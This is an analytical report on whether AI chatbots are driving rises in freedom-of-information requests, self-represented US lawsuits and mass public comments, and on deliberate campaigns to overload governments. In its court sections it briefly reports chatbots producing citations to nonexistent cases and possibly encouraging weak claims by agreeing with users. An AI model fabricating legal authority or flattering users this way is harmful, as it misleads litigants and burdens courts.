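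Much of this growth comes from requests for military service records. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence began to transfer 9.7 million of these records to the National Archives. The ministry had treated applications for them as ordinary business, but the National Archives counts them as FOI requests. It received 321% more requests in 2025 than in 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). In the first quarter of 2025 it received about 8,200, more than a third of the national total. If that quarter was typical, the National Archives accounts for about 70% of the rise since 2022.

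For this reason Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, counts only requests to government departments. These rose by 21% in 2025, from 38,536 to 46,545, with large increases at the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions. Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause. For AI to explain the whole rise, about 17% of the 2025 requests would have to be ones that nobody would have made without it. If people used AI to write 30% of requests, that would be more than half of the AI-written ones.

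AI might account for the whole increase in requests, because so many people use chatbots. Freedman cites a survey in which 63% of the British population had used one by May 2026. One extra request a year from one user in several thousand would be enough. But a small change in something else could also explain the increase. Miller half-jokingly asks whether AI or the Liberal Democrats are generating more requests, since Britain's third party regularly sends them to public bodies to get stories into the press.

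The growth then slowed sharply. In the first quarter of 2026 departments received 11,517 requests, only about 2% more than a year earlier, and requests to the Department for Work and Pensions fell. Perhaps most people inclined to send AI-written requests had started by early 2025, or perhaps the 2025 jump had other causes. Either way, one year of 21% growth is a poor basis for predicting later years.

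Freedom of information requests have grown at very different rates in other countries, although people there can use the same chatbots. In Ireland they rose by 11% in 2025, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information*. They had grown by about 4% a year over the previous decade. New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2026) reported a record number of completed requests for the first half of 2026, but only about 3% more than in the previous six months. Agencies answered 98.4% of them on time.

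British departments answered 88% of requests on time in early 2026, down from 91% a year earlier. The 39 bodies refused only 208 of their 20,592 requests as vexatious or repeated. They refused 2,196 because the work would have cost too much, and had to ask the requester to clarify another 2,010. If AI makes requests broader and vaguer, as officials say, cost refusals and requests for clarification should grow faster than the total number of requests.

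The strain is easier to see in the bodies that handle appeals. The Scottish Information Commissioner closed 14% more cases in 2025–26, but appeals rose by 83%.

### Councils, MPs and chatbot users

Many newer reports come from local government. In November 2026, Thomas reported that AI-assisted messages to Newport council could obscure important issues and add to the workload. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes British public bodies struggling with an "AI clog". The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (May 2026) reported that such requests were increasing. These accounts rest on what staff notice, so they are better evidence of a change in style than of a change in the number of people writing.

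There is even less evidence on MPs' offices. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for contacting government, lists letters to elected representatives among the channels where the effort of writing has kept volumes low. It discusses what to do if MPs' casework is increasing but does not estimate any increase.

Publicity and AI can also combine to raise the number of filings. In 2026 a go-kart track in Sydney faced losing its lease, and its operators appealed for help on social media. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions, many of them written with AI. The previous record was 800. Hardly anyone would have written without the appeal, and AI may have led more people to do so.

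The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. The submissions averaged only about 94 words each, and at 240 words a minute one person could read them all in about 24 hours. Staff would have to spend most of the 45 days sorting, summarising and replying. The problem would be much worse in a court, where a judge must weigh each argument.

Iscenko and colleagues, whom Schmitz and colleagues cite, classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as help with dealing with government. At that rate, a person who sends Gemini 20 requests a week would ask about government roughly ten times a year. That is a lot of contact if even a few of those conversations end in a filing, though most may not. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a tax letter may never phone the tax office. The 1% figure therefore shows that people use AI to deal with government, but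 not whether this increases or reduces the work that reaches officials.

Filing with AI has also become easier since most of these surges began. Schmitz, in comments reported by Сизов, recalled that early users had to gather the background and write careful instructions for ChatGPT, but said they can now photograph an official letter and get a fairly good reply in one go. People who lacked the skill or patience to file with AI in 2023 may be able to do so now.

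### Data that would separate AI from other causes

Public bodies could start by asking people on the online filing form whether a chatbot suggested the filing and whether they would have filed without one. Some people would answer carelessly or dishonestly, but the replies would describe actual filers, whereas a survey of the general public relies on people remembering correctly what an FOI request is.

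Bodies could also measure the length and wording of the filings they hold. Software that detects AI text is too unreliable to judge a single letter, but it can estimate fairly well how many of several thousand letters contain AI text if a body first checks how often it wrongly flags letters that predate ChatGPT. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of the letters from 2019 and flags 25% of this year's. If it catches 80% of letters with AI text, then about 27% of this year's letters contain some, because 80% of 27% plus 5% of the other 73% is about 25%. Bodies could repeat this each year as AI writing changes. They would still need the survey to find out how many of the people who used AI would have written anyway.

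Comparisons within the same office would help rule out the economy and new laws as causes of a rise in filings. A benefits office might have one form with fixed boxes and another with an open text field. A recession should raise the use of both, whereas AI that makes text easier to write should raise the use of the second more. Researchers could also compare complaints bodies with and without recent rule changes, and urgent and ordinary cases in every German state. Courts should also report success rates by filing year to show whether newer claims are weaker.

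AI companies could publish monthly counts of conversations about particular services in each country. If conversations about housing complaints repeatedly rose a few weeks before the complaints did, the evidence that AI was the cause would be much stronger. Schmitz and colleagues suggest combining this kind of usage data with surveys and records of filing volumes over longer periods.

Basic counts of filings are missing for most public bodies. mySociety asks for system-wide figures on the volume of demand, where it goes and what people want. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, nobody collects FOI statistics centrally for bodies outside central government, although central government handles only a small share of requests. Larger bodies are supposed to publish their own figures, but Rosenbaum finds that many do not. Better data are available for the US federal courts because their filings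 are public, and researchers have begun to measure how many people file without a lawyer and how much they write.

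## What do court records show about AI-assisted lawsuits?

US federal courts receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. These courts are hard to use for "pro se" litigants, people who represent themselves without a lawyer. Filing costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts, and the complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible.

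Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined whether chatbots had led more people to sue without a lawyer. They used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005 and 46 million docket entries, which list what the parties file and the judge orders in each case. They excluded prisoners, who file under different rules, and mass litigation, which can dominate the totals. In 2020, mass litigation brought 196,000 self-represented filings to one court in northern Florida.

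### More people are suing without a lawyer

| Fiscal year (ending in September) | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Shah and Levy describe the number of cases with lawyers as essentially flat, though their figures imply about 206,000 in fiscal 2025, roughly 7% above the earlier average. Self-represented cases made up 59% of the total growth. Because the number of cases with lawyers did not fall, most of the new self-represented litigants probably would not otherwise have gone to court, rather than having dropped their lawyers.

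Nearly all of the growth came from cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer, which rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This fits the AI explanation, because a chatbot can help someone decide to sue, but defendants don't choose whether to be sued.

Shah and Levy divided 86 types of lawsuit into two groups by how often people had filed them without a lawyer before AI. The "simple" group includes civil rights cases (51% self-represented) and foreclosures (31%), and the "complex" group includes patents (3%) and product liability (4%). The self-represented share rose steeply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. Drafting is a larger part of the work in simple cases, and about 63% of simple cases belong to types for which the courts publish a standard complaint form.

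One problem with this comparison is that the simple group also includes petitions from immigrants challenging their detention, and the number of those depends on how many people the government detains. In Colorado, the chief federal magistrate judge expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026 because of these petitions and AI-assisted suits, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). But detention cannot explain the whole national rise. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a second study of federal records, found that after ChatGPT's release, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases and hardly changed in intellectual property cases.

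All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. A local cause, such as one court opening a help desk, can't explain such a widespread rise, but a national cause other than AI could.

### Immigration lawsuits in Vermont

Vermont had the most extreme growth in self-represented cases, from about 45 a year to 307 in fiscal 2023 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs wanted a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring an official to carry out a duty. They had applied to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for green cards, citizenship or other benefits, and some had waited two years or more. People on online forums shared instructions for suing the agency's director in Vermont, whose small court has a reputation for speed. One Reddit user described having Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and paying a freelance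 lawyer $150 to check it.

Each of these people had a real application and complaint about the delay. But as with Britain's asylum appeals, delays at one office created more work for another.

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, dates the viral Reddit guide to December 2024, after the fiscal year in which Vermont's filings peaked. Other guides had circulated since 2023, and some also recommended AI, but a good template would have saved people much of the same work. Shah and Levy's method also classifies these cases as complex because few people had previously filed them without a lawyer, so it misses at least one kind of lawsuit that became easy to file.

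Vermont has little effect on the national result. Leaving it out lowers the self-represented share for fiscal 2024 by about half a percentage point.

### How much extra work the courts have

Shah and Levy measured the courts' workload by counting docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. They had full data for 54 of the 94 federal district courts. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries before AI and 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38%.

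The total number of entries per court from all self-represented cases rose by 158%, to 2.58 times its earlier level. If entries per case are 1.38 times as high, each court must have about 1.87 times as many cases. Growth in the number of cases therefore contributed more to the increase than growth in entries per case. Most of the increase in total entries came in 2025, and the average increase since late 2022 was only 64%.

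Cases in which both sides had lawyers also became busier, rising from an average of 18.2 entries to 22.5. The increase per case was smaller than in self-represented cases, but there are about five times as many cases with lawyers. If the averages held in every court all year, cases with lawyers would have added about 1.1 million entries a year and self-represented cases about 570,000. On this rough estimate, two-thirds of the new paperwork came from cases with lawyers, who can also use AI.

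Courts have not become slower at closing self-represented cases. Among those filed in fiscal 2023 to 2025, the share that ended within 180 days was in the same range as before the pandemic. Shah and Levy calculated this share using only cases filed at least 180 days before their data stopped. The average length of finished cases would have been misleading, because any recently filed case that has finished must have been short.

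The warning reported in Harrison Dupré's *MIT Expert Warns Courts “Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt”* has therefore not come true so far. Courts now close more than 4,000 self-represented cases a quarter within 180 days, about twice as many as before. They may have had spare time, or they may be giving each case less attention, but the records don't include the hours judges and clerks work. A slowdown could still appear in longer cases, because Shah and Levy's one-year measure does not yet cover cases filed in 2025, when docket activity rose most.

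### What judges say

A docket entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a 200-page motion, so the number of entries does not show how much time a court spends on them. With 2.58 times as many entries, a court would need to spend 61% less time on each one to keep its workload the same. Judges disagree about whether AI makes filings quicker or slower to handle.

Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, has called the trend toward AI-assisted lawsuits "an existential threat to the federal courts". The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* recounts one of his cases, first reported by the New York Times. Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. The court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, Sauve sued again with help from ChatGPT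 and Claude. The new complaint was typed, and he added 50 more filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him.

Court staff had to read and record every filing before Schiltz dismissed the case again, in a 14-page ruling. He also ordered that any further filings from Sauve be shredded. Sauve had already sued without AI, so AI did not create this dispute, but it made the second round much longer.

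Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through motions drafted with AI faster than those that litigants write themselves. Judges must read self-represented filings charitably, and some are handwritten and barely legible. Braswell still has to watch for invented cases, but she generally understands the arguments better. She also said that litigants who once struggled to explain why they wanted a piece of evidence now answer confidently after rehearsing with a chatbot.

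According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, has seen better complaints and more informed responses. She also recalls a brief that seemed sensible until she found that it cited nonexistent cases.

Chatbots can also make cases harder to settle. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop and asked for $700,000, far more than the case was worth. When Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff did not deny it.

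Both accounts may be accurate. A single AI-written motion may be easier to read than a handwritten one, but a litigant who files 50 of them creates far more work. Schiltz and Braswell also describe the cases they remember, and neither has published figures on how long filings take.

### How many complaints contain AI text?

Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, to check 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. They selected the complaints by choosing random days and random civil cases. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

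If AI caused the whole rise in self-represented cases, about 44% of those filed in fiscal 2025 would not exist without it. The 18% figure does not rule this out, because the sample also contains complaints written by lawyers. Self-represented complaints are under-represented in the sample, which comes from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critical reply to the study, mistakenly describes all 1,600 documents as self-represented filings.

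The extra self-represented cases should therefore be compared with all civil cases, of which they make up about 7%. Pangram flagged a larger share of the sampled complaints in 2025, so there are enough flagged complaints to match the extra cases. This does not show that AI caused the rise, because lawyers may have written many of the flagged complaints.

Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints, all from self-represented litigants, in civil rights and other cases based on federal statutes. The study scored each complaint on how much its sentences varied in length, how often it used words typical of AI, and how varied its vocabulary was. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the increase in the share of high scores since its release is more useful than the share itself. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints, 4.3 points among those on standard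 court forms, and 9.8 points overall.

Cohen-Sasson counts an average of 6,423 cases a quarter filed by plaintiffs without a lawyer after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before. The increase equals about 35% of the later cases, more than three times the increase in high-scoring complaints.

The score probably misses a lot of AI use. People can ask a chatbot whether they have a case and then write the complaint themselves, or edit the chatbot's draft until it no longer sounds like AI. If the score flagged AI-written complaints only 40 percentage points more often than human ones, an increase of 13.9 points would mean AI wrote about 35% of the freely written complaints. Nobody has measured how often the score detects AI text in real complaints, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

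*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes tests in which two other detectors, including an open version of Pangram, each missed about 28% of fully AI-written text.

Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind Shah and Levy's detector did not include legal text, and that such tools wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely resolves the first objection, at least for human writing. This result does less to resolve the second, because lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints.

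AI use may be higher in state courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. They calibrated their detection method for the study because ordinary detectors struggle with legal vocabulary and standard phrases.

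### Do the new cases succeed?

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of their cases between 1998 and 2017, according to Gizmodo, so there was little room for results to get worse. Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days before AI, and 63% afterwards. Among the same group of cases, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, losses at judgment fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

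Georgetown Law interprets these figures as a possible gain for people without lawyers, because they lose less and settle more. The gain is smaller than it looks, because most dismissals are also defeats, and dismissals and losing judgments together fell only from 79% to 76%. Still, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records don't show settlement amounts, but if they are about the same as before, more than twice as many people now get something from going to court.

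Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others, and that 48% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39%. The complaints that looked AI-written also cited more law, with a median of about six citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI makes a complaint look more professional without making the claim stronger, that easier drafting brings in weaker cases, and that chatbots may encourage people by agreeing with them.

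Part of this gap may come from timing. Suppose judges dismiss half of all cases after six months, and the other half settle after 18. Of the cases filed two years ago, 50% ended in dismissal. Of those filed one year ago, only the dismissed cases have ended, so the dismissal rate among finished cases is 100%. Cohen-Sasson compared only finished cases, and flagged complaints are probably newer on average because AI use has grown. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending but did not use a fixed window like Shah and Levy's.

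The two studies are compatible. If 14% of complaints were AI-written and judges dismissed those at a rate 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point, which would be easy to miss in Shah and Levy's totals.

Neither study shows AI helping people win judgments. Among the flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample, only 47 had a clear judgment for one side, and plaintiffs won about three of those. Some people who used AI have succeeded in court, including a man who won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in a cross-border custody case after using ChatGPT to help write his motions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). No database tracks wins, but one that tracks rulings on improper AI use recorded 52 in February 2026, up from two a year earlier, according to Bloomberg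 Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

More capable AI may not change this much. Matthew Brown, a defendant in a federal securities case, used a network of AI agents for research, drafting, evidence and preparing to question witnesses. The court still ruled against him on part of the liability question without a trial, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026). One case is limited evidence about the odds of winning, especially as Brown may have had a weak defence.

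### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy argue that the break from the earlier pattern is hard to explain unless AI played a part, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI.

Georgetown Law offers two other explanations, the first being economic hardship. Self-represented filings had been growing since 2021, household debt has reached $18.8 trillion, and the self-represented share of cases rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, around the last financial crisis. This fairly challenges the idea that the share was steady before AI. But people in debt usually end up in court because someone sues them, and the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. The growth since 2021 also began as a recovery from the pandemic. In one of Shah and Levy's two datasets,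 the share was back at its 2019 level of 14.1% in fiscal 2022, then reached 19.9% in 2025.

The hardship explanation also fits poorly with who is filing. Courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the filing counts, this suggests that the number of plaintiffs with waivers grew by about 30% and the number without by about 70%. People can be short of money without qualifying for a waiver, but if poverty were the main cause, the share with waivers should have risen.

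Georgetown Law's other explanation is that the federal government stopped enforcing many consumer and civil rights laws in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. This could account for some of the 10,000 cases added in fiscal 2025, but self-represented filings were already about 8,300 above the old average in fiscal 2024.

Court records directly show the growth in cases and docket entries, but AI's share of that growth has to be inferred. If AI caused only the increase in complaints that score high on AI detectors, it would explain a little over a quarter of the rise in cases. Its share is probably larger, because detectors miss edited text and the use of AI for advice, and because the growth came among plaintiffs, in cases that depend heavily on drafting. But AI is unlikely to explain all of the growth, since some AI users would have sued anyway and changes in federal policy probably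 added cases in 2025.

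## Has anyone overloaded a government on purpose?

Most of the people behind the rise in American lawsuits acted separately, each hoping to win a case. Vendors also act separately when they answer US agencies' questions about what they can supply. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that AI-generated answers have inundated federal offices, and that a Transportation Department official described a government-wide effort to deal with them. Each vendor wants a contract and gains nothing if the agency is too busy to award one.

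### When a surge is an attack

A surge of filings is an attack if someone intends to strain the government or to gain something by straining it. Attackers usually coordinate and choose a vulnerable target, often at its busiest time. Coordination is the least reliable of these signs because one person with the right software can now file as much as an organisation once did. Intent matters most, but it is hard to prove because it rarely shows in any single filing.

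Trying to sway a decision is also different from trying to exhaust the people who make it. A company that arranges 20,000 letters against a rule wants officials to count and believe them, which an exhausted office could not do. The letters take up staff time, but the main harm is that they mislead the office about public opinion.

### Claiming welfare to force a reform

The best-known plan to overload a government relied only on valid claims. In *The Weight of the Poor*, published in the American magazine The Nation, Piven and Cloward (1966) proposed a drive to enrol everyone entitled to welfare. They estimated that for every person receiving it, at least one more qualified. New York City was spending more than $500 million a year on about 500,000 recipients, and they calculated that even a 20% rise would cost about $100 million. If everyone they thought eligible had claimed, spending would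 have roughly doubled in a city already short of revenue.

Piven and Cloward wanted a guaranteed national income. They expected the cost and the disorder in welfare offices to set groups of Democratic voters in the big cities against each other, until the party's national leaders took over the problem. As delays grew, campaigners would demand that welfare offices accept a signed statement from each applicant instead of investigating them. Poor people would only have to claim benefits they were already legally entitled to.

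This plan was hostile, coordinated and carefully targeted, but an official reading the applications would have found nothing wrong with any of them. In a 2015 introduction to the article, Piven rejected the later charge that she and Cloward had wanted to bring down American capitalism, and said they had hoped to force changes in income support.

The number of people on the main family benefit more than doubled over the next decade, but the article explains little of the increase. A welfare rights movement was already forming, and courts struck down several of the rules that had kept people out. In 1970 the House of Representatives passed a form of guaranteed income for families, but the Senate never approved it. In 1972 the federal government took over support for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. Piven links that change to the pressure that rising rolls put on states and cities.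 Families with children stayed in the old system, and in 1996 Congress replaced it with one that limited how long they could receive help.

### Scientologists and the IRS

The Church of Scientology fought the IRS for about 25 years after the agency withdrew the tax exemption of its main California church in 1967. Members also tried to deduct what they paid for the church's courses and counselling, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1989. By the early 1990s the church and its members had more than 2,000 lawsuits against the agency. Most came from individual members seeking those deductions, who had a real stake in the result, but the suits also served the church's campaign.

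In October 1993 the IRS granted the exemption to the church and about 150 related bodies. The church paid $12.5 million and ended its litigation. Members could now deduct payments that the Supreme Court had ruled nondeductible.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits worked. A federal court had ruled against one of the church's main corporations the year before the settlement, so the IRS had little reason to fear losing. In 1997 the New York Times reported that the agency had set up a special committee to negotiate, bypassing its usual procedure. Ending the litigation was part of the settlement, so the suits clearly had some bargaining value.

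It is much harder to say that the IRS would have refused the exemption without the lawsuits, because nobody can separate their effect from the effect of everything else. The church was applying other kinds of pressure, including private investigators who looked into the lives of IRS officials. The agency had also spent two years examining the church's finances, and it said that it decided on the merits.

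### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received about 22 million. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

The fake comments came from both sides, years before ChatGPT. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign whose marketing firms submitted 8.5 million comments, mostly using people's names without their consent. That was roughly 50 cents a comment. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student filed 7.7 million comments under invented names at almost no cost.

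Neither effort seems to have changed the result. The FCC's chairman had announced the repeal plan before the comments arrived and had the votes to pass it, and it passed 3 to 2. The industry wanted a decision it already expected to appear to have popular support. The campaign is therefore a much better example of counterfeit opinion than of overload, although investigators needed years to establish who had sent the comments.

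### Election offices

American election offices have faced campaigns that look more like attempts to exhaust staff. Before the 2022 midterm elections, people mobilised by national groups sent local offices large numbers of requests for records such as voting machine serial numbers and security protocols. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for voting rights, describes this as using transparency laws to distract and overload officials when they most needed to prepare for the vote. Its account does not give the number of requests or the staff time they took.

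Many people who sent these requests probably believed the 2020 election was stolen and wanted evidence. The organisers may have wanted evidence too, but they chose the weeks when answering would be most disruptive. Sincere requests can therefore be part of a campaign whose organisers have an aim the senders don't share.

Mass challenges to voters' registrations add work for the same offices. In Georgia, a 2021 law confirmed that one voter could challenge any number of others. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, counted nearly 100,000 challenges there by 2023, almost all from six activists. If each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take eight full-time staff a year, with the work spread over many counties. County boards rejected most of the challenges, but officials still had to check them.

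The 2022 requests and many of Georgia's challenges predate ChatGPT. Compiling a list of suspect registrations takes software that compares databases, but not necessarily a language model. Schmitz and colleagues include voter challenges among their cases of AI-related flooding, and found both more submissions and more complex ones. AI may have made a later round of challenges easier, but a group as small as the six activists could already do this without it.

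### The campaign against Southern California's appliance rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. According to Canary Media, they would also have pushed manufacturers to raise heat pumps and heat-pump water heaters to 90% of their heater sales by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

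Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, which describes its advocacy platform as AI-powered. Agenda items usually draw only a handful of comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, found that public affairs consultant Matt Klink had taken credit for the campaign. Klink did not say who paid for it or how much it cost. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but that does not show that the company was involved.

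The district was suspicious of the messages and checked their wording and metadata. It then contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three said they had not written. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. Even if the people who replied were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of about 4% would have produced all the messages without any fabricated senders.

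AI's part in the campaign is also unclear. A commentary published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, calls the opposition a mirage generated by an AI-powered platform. The Los Angeles Times was more careful, saying only that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's website advertises AI writing help that lets supporters send letters that differ from one another. The company did not answer the newspaper's questions.

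People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. That is believable, because two members changing their votes would have reversed the result. But nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also told the board they opposed the rules. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The emails may have tipped the vote, but any of these other pressures could have too.

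California lawmakers later urged the state's attorney general to investigate the campaign, in a letter also addressed to four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules. By early 2026 no formal investigation had begun. Officials elsewhere have had similar suspicions. In North Carolina, a batch of similar emails supported a gas pipeline. In the San Francisco Bay Area, residents said they had never sent the comments on pollution rules submitted in their names. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy sent to officials in several communities.

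### Comments on Japan's energy plan

Japan's government consulted the public in the winter of 2024–25 on an energy plan that called for making the most of nuclear power. It received 41,421 comments, the most ever for such a plan, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Cabinet approves 7th Strategic Energy Plan*. The industry ministry found that 46 people had each sent ten or more comments, 3,940 in total. One person sent 457. Most of the 3,940 opposed nuclear power, and the ministry believes that the senders used AI. The figures on these senders come from the newspaper Sankei, as summarised by nishio (2025) in *Massive public comment submission with generated AI*. The ministry also found people discussing AI drafts on social media and some groups taking turns to send comments.

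This was a coordinated campaign with a clear target, but its members were trying to be heard, not to overload the government. No company or party appears in the account as a sponsor. The burden was not large either. At five minutes each, the 3,940 comments from the 46 people would take one person almost nine weeks to read, compared with nearly two years for all 41,421. Without them, the consultation would still have received more than 37,000 comments.

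The comments did not lead the Cabinet to restore the government's old commitment to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. It approved the plan without that commitment on 18 February 2025, a day after the government published the results of the consultation. We can infer little about AI from this, because comments that nobody had questioned did not change the target in a separate climate plan either, though more than 80% of them wanted a more ambitious target than the government proposed.

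The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group that opposes nuclear power, argues that the real decisions come earlier. According to Arab News Japan's *Japanese government is ignoring public opinion, anti-nuclear group says* (2025), the group says the government admitted changing the wording on nuclear power at the request of the industry and of local governments that host plants. CNIC also says in *Government’s alarming revision of the public comment system* that morale naturally falls when staff spend long hours processing comments they expect to make no difference.

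Officials may suspect that comments are coordinated but be unable to prove it. In 2025, a gender equality plan in Japan drew more than 30 times as many comments as in the previous round, and over 90% opposed letting married couples keep separate surnames. *Govt Flooded with Public Comments against Dual Surnames* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that members of the government's expert panel noticed awkward sentences and repeated phrases. However, the person who suggested a coordinated effort leads a group that wants the reform, and so has a reason to doubt that the opposing comments are real.

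### Who would gain

Companies have the simplest motive, because delaying a rule can be worth far more than a campaign costs. Broadband firms paid $4.2 million for comments on regulation that affected their whole industry. But companies usually gain more from false support than from a paralysed regulator, since they also need permits and rulings from it. Intermediaries that file claims in bulk also need the office that processes them to keep working.

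Movements are more likely to want the strain itself, as Piven and Cloward did, because disruption gives people with little money or access a way to bargain. A movement that distrusts an institution can also be satisfied just to see it struggle. If an election office misses a deadline because it was answering records requests, the people who sent them may take the delay as confirmation of their suspicions.

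A hostile foreign state could gain from slowing another country's courts or benefit payments, and from the distrust that follows, even if it didn't care how any individual case was decided. But no known case has come to light in which a government used mass filings, with or without AI, to disable another country's offices. About half a million of the 2017 net neutrality comments carried Russian email addresses, but an address proves very little about who sent a comment, and the New York investigation traced most of the fake comments to American companies and one student.

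The closest documented case involved people arriving at borders rather than paperwork. In 2021 Belarus helped migrants reach its borders with Lithuania, Latvia and Poland, which the European Union described as an attempt to put pressure on its members. Lithuania recorded 81 irregular crossings from Belarus in 2020, and more than 4,000 in 2021 by August. Many of the migrants had their own reasons to seek asylum, separate from Belarus's reason for helping them. Lithuania responded by turning people back at the border, and in 2025 Poland suspended the right to claim asylum at its border with Belarus. The asylum systems did not collapse, but people with valid claims lost a way to make them.

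### Does AI remove what kept such campaigns rare?

Schmitz and colleagues argue that deliberate overload has been rare enough for officials to handle case by case because filing takes effort, and that AI agents could make it much more frequent. The argument is weak for short comments, which already cost only 50 cents each in 2017. Organisers could have sent millions more if they had seen any use for them.

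The Brennan Center points out that investigators uncovered the fake FCC comments because hundreds of thousands were so alike, but a language model can word each one differently. Officials may not notice that AI wrote the messages. In a 2020 experiment described by the Brennan Center, researchers sent more than 7,000 state legislators about 35,000 emails, half written by people and half by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Legislators replied to both kinds equally often on three of the six issues, and on the other three the reply rate for AI emails was only about 2% lower on average.

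The labour argument is stronger for filings that require legal work. Piven and Cloward thought their plan would need organisers from churches and the civil rights movement, volunteer lawyers, handbooks, and advocates who had learned the welfare rules. A chatbot can do much of what the advocates and handbooks would have done. But two thousand federal lawsuits would still cost $810,000 in fees at today's $405 each, unless the plaintiffs were poor enough for a waiver, and each would need someone willing to be named as the plaintiff. Bringing people together can also remain hard even if AI does the writing.

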